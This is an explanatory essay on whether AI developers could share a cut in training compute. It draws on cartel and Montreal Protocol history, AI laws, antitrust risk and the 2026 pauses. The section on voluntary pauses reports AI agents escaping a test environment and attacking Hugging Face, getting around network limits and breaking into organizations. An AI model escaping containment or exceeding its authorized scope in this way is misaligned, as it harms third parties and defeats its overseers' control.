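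Roche of Switzerland, BASF of Germany and Takeda of Japan fixed the price of vitamin B1 from 1991. Within three years, the cartel's share of the world market fell from 70% to 52% as Chinese supply grew. If total sales stayed the same, the members' sales fell by 26% and other producers' sales grew by 60%. The cartel ended in 1994.

Chinese producers had low costs and might have expanded even without the cartel, so its high price may not have caused all of this growth. But a comparison with other vitamins suggests that outsiders did matter. Roche and BASF also led cartels in vitamins A and E, which are harder to make and had few outside suppliers. Those cartels lasted from 1989 until the authorities uncovered them in 1999. The companies and their managers were largely the same, so differences in honesty or patience are unlikely to explain why these cartels lasted longer.

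Export controls limit Chinese AI developers' access to chips, an obstacle that Chinese vitamin makers did not face. A shared cut among American developers would be more vulnerable to Chinese competition if those controls ended or if Chinese companies learned to make enough advanced chips.

### The Montreal Protocol: unequal producers and a shared danger

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for freezing CFC production and consumption near 1986 levels and then halving them by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to end both almost completely by 1996.

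The producers had different interests. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they accounted for only about 2% of its revenue. It could develop substitutes, but these would cost more, and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. Historians disagree about how far ahead of its competitors DuPont was in developing them. European producers were more reluctant to accept a limit. The European Community at first proposed limiting factory capacity, which would have let its underused plants increase production.

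The Montreal Protocol used 1986 as its baseline, so nobody could gain by building up production after the signing. It made an exception for plants already under construction in some countries, which mainly helped the Soviet Union. AI developers with half-finished data centres would probably ask for a similar exception.

Countries could also transfer production rights, so one plant could run at full capacity while another closed, which was cheaper than running both at half capacity. In the United States, the government gave producers and importers tradable allowances based on their 1986 volumes. Scarcity would raise the price of CFCs and give allowance holders a windfall, so Congress taxed CFCs from 1990. The initial rate of $1.37 a pound was more than the common CFCs had cost.

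The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person ten extra years to meet its limits. Those limits were based on each country's average for 1995–1997, so these countries could still increase production in the meantime, and China did. In 1990, richer countries agreed to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals through a fund, and China and India then joined the protocol. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. It promised China $150 million and India $82 million for closing their CFC factories, and paid in instalments as production fell.

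The treaty also used trade limits to press other countries to join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying their products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992. Barrett, whose earlier models predicted little success for treaties, has argued that these trade limits were essential to this one's success. The threat to restrict trade was credible because the limits also protected members from competitors that kept using cheaper CFCs. The treaty could take effect only after countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

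The treaty had an unusual advantage, though. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefit to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would far exceed the cost. The United States would have gained even if it had acted alone.

### The hidden production of CFC-11

By 2010, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which foam makers had used for insulation. In 2018, a team led by the American government chemist Stephen Montzka reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, and concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again.

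A second team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from an environmental group had found Chinese foam makers that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the alternatives. The Chinese authorities inspected the industry and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

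The breach continued for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. The added emissions were less than 5% of the late-1980s peak, so they delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Air monitoring in another country can't detect a hidden training run, and in Gan's two-country example, a follower that cheated could catch up within a year.

### How the cases compare with training compute

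| Case | Outsiders' capacity | Substitutes | Compensation | Enforcement by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, 2022–2023 | very small in DRAM | few | none | none |
| Polysilicon, 2025–2026 | about a fifth of Chinese capacity outside the six firms | few | planned buyouts, mostly unfunded | ban on coordination, then energy and cost rules |
| Aluminium, from 2017 | about 40% of world output, outside China | recycled aluminium, other metals | sale of capacity rights | closure orders and a cap |
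| Vitamin B1, 1991–1994 | from 30% to 48% of the market | none | none for outsiders | against the cartel |
| Montreal Protocol | shrank as countries joined | available at a higher cost | a fund and longer deadlines | national laws and trade limits |

The Montreal Protocol is the closest comparison for a government-imposed cut in training compute. It protected a commons, its members differed greatly in wealth and technology, and they could deny outsiders something valuable. Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could likewise withhold them from countries that don't join.

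The main weakness of the CFC treaty as a comparison is that substitutes for compute don't reduce the harm. A refrigerator that uses a different chemical still keeps food cold and does far less damage to the ozone layer, but a developer that replaces compute with better algorithms still ends up with the same dangerous model. Innovation therefore made the CFC limit easier to keep and more effective, whereas it could make a compute limit less effective. CFC damage also accumulated gradually across thousands of users, so the treaty could survive small breaches, while a single breach might be enough to defeat a compute limit.

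If developers tried to agree on a cut themselves, polysilicon would be the better comparison. A few large firms had most of the capacity and wanted others to close, while local governments had reasons to protect their own companies. Competition law was also an obstacle, even though the national government shared the aim. But polysilicon producers were losing money on what they sold and had months of unsold stock, whereas AI developers with customers waiting would lose revenue as soon as they cut back.

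The vitamin cartels are most useful for judging how long such an agreement could last if some developers stayed out of it. The cartels' competitors needed only three years to take a large part of the market. An AI developer outside the agreement might need longer to obtain enough chips and electricity, or much less time if members leased it their unused data centres.

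## Unequal regulation, and what AI developers did in 2026

The European Union, California and New York have adopted laws on advanced AI that mainly require tests, reports and safety plans. The laws don't limit how much a developer may train or how fast its models may improve. But each law has to define which developers it covers, as a law imposing a shared cut would, and that definition determines who bears the burden.

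### Thresholds for compute and revenue

| Law | Takes effect | Who has the strictest duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for new general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
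| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. Unless the developer can show that the presumption is wrong, it must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In California, a developer with a very large model but little revenue has lighter duties. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

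Neither compute threshold distinguishes between the leading American developers. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly 7 million chip-hours. At October 2026 rental prices, that costs about $19 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five large US developers by compute, could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in under five days at the end of 2025 if it had used all its chips for one training run.

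A fixed threshold can also miss capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, after two years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That run would be far below California's threshold but just above the EU's.

A revenue test leaves out developers that have plenty of money but few sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a laboratory owned by Google or Meta can't avoid the strictest duties by selling little itself.

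The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. The maximum EU fine is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $30 billion, that is $900 million, while California's $1 million fine is 0.003% of its revenue. The €15 million limit applies to companies with revenue below €500 million and is harshest for the smallest of them. A company with revenue of €100 million could lose 15% of it.

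### Fixed costs and the incentive to stay small

Writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $600 million would spend 3.3% of its revenue on it, and one with $30 billion would spend less than 0.1%.

If the rule starts at $500 million in revenue and a developer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $67 million more revenue to recover the cost of crossing the threshold. Its profit would therefore be higher at just under $500 million than anywhere between $500 million and $567 million. Firms respond to such thresholds. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found unusually many firms with 49.

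AI developers have less reason to stop at a threshold because they grow so fast. At Anthropic's recent growth rate, revenue would rise from $500 million to $567 million in about two and a half weeks. There is little evidence that any leading developer has kept a model small or moved its headquarters to avoid these laws. The laws are too new for much research, and a developer that stayed under a compute limit for legal reasons would not need to announce it.

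Privacy law provides some evidence that a common rule can favour large companies. A study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, and Google gained market share. But the effect faded within the year, and websites choosing among advertising tools are only distantly comparable to companies training AI models.

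Critics of Anthropic expect AI regulation to have a similar effect. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that rules for laboratories with large legal departments would let established companies shut out newcomers. A high revenue threshold weakens this objection because it exempts the smallest newcomers. The objection applies better to a company that has just crossed the threshold, because it must bear the full cost of compliance with less revenue than its larger rivals.

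A company can also meet the formal requirements of a rule without following its intent. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for the Californian law alongside its own scaling policy. He doubts that a regulator could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling developer to game. How much a reporting rule burdens a company therefore depends partly on how seriously the company takes it. A limit on chips or electricity would be harder to game, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

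### Foreign markets, public contracts and open weights

The EU's rules cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Leaving the EU market costs some developers more than others because they make more profit there. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company that makes an annual profit of $50 million in Europe before that cost will stay, and one that makes $10 million has a reason to leave.

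In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, from European users, saying the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about training on personal data, not the AI Act. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. Meta and Google both have large advertising businesses in Europe but made opposite choices, so dependence on the European market can't fully explain which companies signed.

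A developer's response to a shared cut also depends on its ties to its own government. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is little more than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But when Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to other defence contractors. Anthropic sued the government. A government could use the same kind of pressure to make developers accept a shared cut or to discourage one.

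The EU waives some paperwork for open-weight models unless they are above the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but this would do little about a model whose weights are already public. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has much less to lose from such an order, and the public gets much less protection.

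### Why a private agreement may be illegal

A government can impose unequal burdens openly, but companies that try to divide a cut among themselves may break competition law, as the Chinese polysilicon producers learned. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good.

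*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products. A court that saw a plain output restriction would not consider the developers' motive, so it may not help them to show that they were protecting a commons rather than acting as a cartel.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In the 1970s a professional society of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers were in effect arguing that competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more open to a safety defence from AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't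 their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before anyone knew how a court would decide.

In Alaga and Schuett's four versions of a coordinated pause, the legal risk grows with the commitment. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are in between, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work. The features that would make an agreement last, such as inspections and consequences for defection, are also the best evidence in court that it exists.

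The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that an agreement's wording and structure would matter. A promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own schedule. An existing statute on joint research partly protects such projects, but it fits poorly with an agreement to do less research.

The threat of damages isn't proportional to a developer's size. A successful plaintiff receives three times the loss. Suppose 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months because of an illegal slowdown. The loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. Each member of the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, and under federal law a member that has paid can't make the others contribute. A small developer could therefore face a claim as large as the leader's, despite having much less to gain from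 the agreement. Chinese developers with few American assets would have less to fear.

### What a government can authorize

If Congress required developers to stop at a certain capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. He also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, describe in their guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidelines would help less than a statute because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

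Informal encouragement by officials doesn't give companies immunity from antitrust law. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. Developers that agreed on a slowdown because the White House liked the idea would probably have no immunity either.

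In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. President Trump dismissed the danger as a "HOAX", and his administration rejected the waiver, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

A good argument for keeping the law strict is that a few companies already have most of the best models and much of the computing power behind them, and they could use a safety agreement to protect their profits. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption for AI developers and wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

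### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September but began with the employees' statement of July.

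The plaintiffs' best evidence is the timing. On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. These men control most of the companies that would have to take part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman also wrote that OpenAI didn't need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. If a court found that the companies had agreed to slow down, the plaintiffs could argue that the agreement was illegal per se, and the companies might never get to present their safety reasons.

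The companies' obvious defence is that they agreed with an opinion and promised each other nothing. Altman's only concrete commitment in his reply was to admit independent evaluators, which doesn't reduce output. Nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty. American courts require more than similar behaviour to prove a conspiracy, a rule that also protected the memory-chip makers. The companies can also point out that they kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched ten days after the essay. Subscribers would have trouble showing what a faster industry would have given them.

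The plaintiffs object only to private agreements between companies, not to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026)). If the court accepts that distinction, most of what OpenAI and Anthropic did later in the year would be permitted.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In the latest reported ruling, in mid-November, the judge denied SpaceXAI's bid to split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and doesn't show whether the judge believes there was an agreement.

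A public appeal for restraint can cause legal trouble even if nobody agrees to it. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had signaled on a call with investors that the company would end a price war if its rival did. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. Amodei's essay, by contrast, addressed the government as well as competitors and gave reasons other than profit.

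### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

| When in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI | training and testing of its most capable models | safety and security work after an agent got around network limits |
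| September | OpenAI | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| by September | Meta | the launch of a Muse model | safety and security |
| November | Anthropic | pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | better security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | general release of new frontier models | its systems for detecting misuse were not good enough |

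In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded with its first pause, stopping some training and restarting it in stages. After another escape in September, it again stopped work on its most capable models. A few days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses limited the use of particular models but did not set a lasting cap on OpenAI's compute.

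OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it paused without knowing what standards its rivals kept. It gives no figure for the disadvantage. By late November, Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model, but its compute had also been growing faster than OpenAI's, so nobody can tell how much the pause contributed to Anthropic's lead.

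Anthropic had once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. In June it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The delay it announced on 30 November went further, because it didn't depend on what other developers did.

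According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic announced the same day that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

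The effect of such a waiting period depends on how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose a developer trains a new model every 120 days and each makes research 50% faster than the one before. Waiting 14 days then lowers average research speed by about 4%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lower it by 17 to 25%. A developer whose new models hardly help with research would slow down very little, so the rule would restrain the companies that have automated their research the most.

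### How much did Anthropic slow down?

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in early November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) and an Associated Press report. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and kept that doubled pace for the rest of the year, it would still advance about 77% more than in a year at the old pace. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller experiments during the delay, so it lost less than six weeks of progress.

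Outsiders also can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date in November and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to begin. A quota based on planned use has the same weakness. But the post also gives a reason to believe that a delay took place. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

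Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because they could have read about it in October and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

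Anthropic may have lost more by releasing a model late. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. This is again the company's own estimate. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

### Replies to the call for pacing

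The developers who supported pacing in September committed to very little. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Musk and Hassabis agreed in public, but their replies set no limits on their companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's own delay of Muse. Meta therefore preferred individual restraint to a common limit, which is also what the plaintiffs in the class action recommend.

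The promise about evaluators proved hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators in but gave them less access than employees have, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property. If he is right, each company still knows less about its rivals' progress than the models of detection require.

Google did not visibly slow its releases during the autumn, though it may have taken precautions that it didn't publicize. According to Freedom Bunker, which isn't a strong source, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's advance, one day before Amodei asked Congress to restrict self-improvement.

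Chinese state media treated the proposal as an attempt to keep China behind. China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism has some basis, since Amodei wants to maintain export controls on chips while democracies slow down. But a newspaper's opinion is poor evidence of what Chinese developers would do. A company short of chips might welcome a slowdown by the leaders and still refuse to join it.

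On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. This was the closest AI developers came to a common commitment in 2026. The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It sets no limit on compute, output or speed, so all the signatories could comply and still race. It may still give auditors some of the information needed for a later limit.

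OpenAI's statement of 30 November came closer to a shared limit. The company wants developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and to show that their safeguards are good enough before they build anything stronger. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers calculate perplexity differently, so they would need to agree on a test before setting a common limit. OpenAI doesn't propose a specific figure or say who would enforce it. Like any cap on the best model, the limit would restrain the leader first and give the others time to catch up.

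### Why did some developers slow down and others not?

Size does little to explain which developers slowed down. Of the three developers with the most compute, OpenAI and Anthropic announced long pauses, while Google DeepMind kept releasing models. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic slowed down to raise their prices, as Saudi Arabia has done with oil, and neither could have moved the whole market by delaying one model.

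A lead is a somewhat better explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models at or near the top in the second half of the year. A leader can lose a few weeks and still be ahead, and it is the first to encounter new dangers. But the American companies were so close together that a few weeks could change their order, and since February Anthropic's policy had made a significant lead a condition for pausing. Amodei described the race as one of a few months' difference, so it is unclear whether Anthropic met that condition.

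OpenAI and Anthropic depend on revenue from their models, so one would expect them to be more reluctant to pause training than Google or Meta. But a pause may not have hurt their sales much, because a company with customers waiting can use the idle chips to serve them. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that spending billions on ever larger models may be a poor sales pitch. This commercial motive is plausible for a company about to sell shares, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped work within weeks of two specific failures.

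Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's two pauses. Each followed an escape by the company's own agents, the second within days. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, and it halted some cybersecurity tests and riskier training for several weeks that summer. It says no incident caused the delay in November. So incidents may explain sudden stops better than they explain planned delays.

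Legal risk and public opinion could have mattered too. By November the class action had made it safer to slow down alone than to negotiate, and both companies were asking for legislation. Even before the September essay, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading laboratories seemed to be slowing without a formal agreement. A technical delay can look like a voluntary one from outside, and companies have a reason to describe technical delays as voluntary.

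With five large developers and at least as many possible causes, these cases can't show which cause mattered most. The two companies that reported the longest pauses also had very capable models, relied on selling them, had suffered public incidents and favoured regulation. Nearly all the information about what they gave up comes from the companies themselves. Better evidence would come from a developer that slowed down while behind its rivals and without a recent incident, or from Google continuing after a failure like OpenAI's. Neither case would show whether developers keep to a shared limit when their rivals might break it. No binding shared cut has been tested in AI, and every developer that paused in 2026 could resume whenever it chose.
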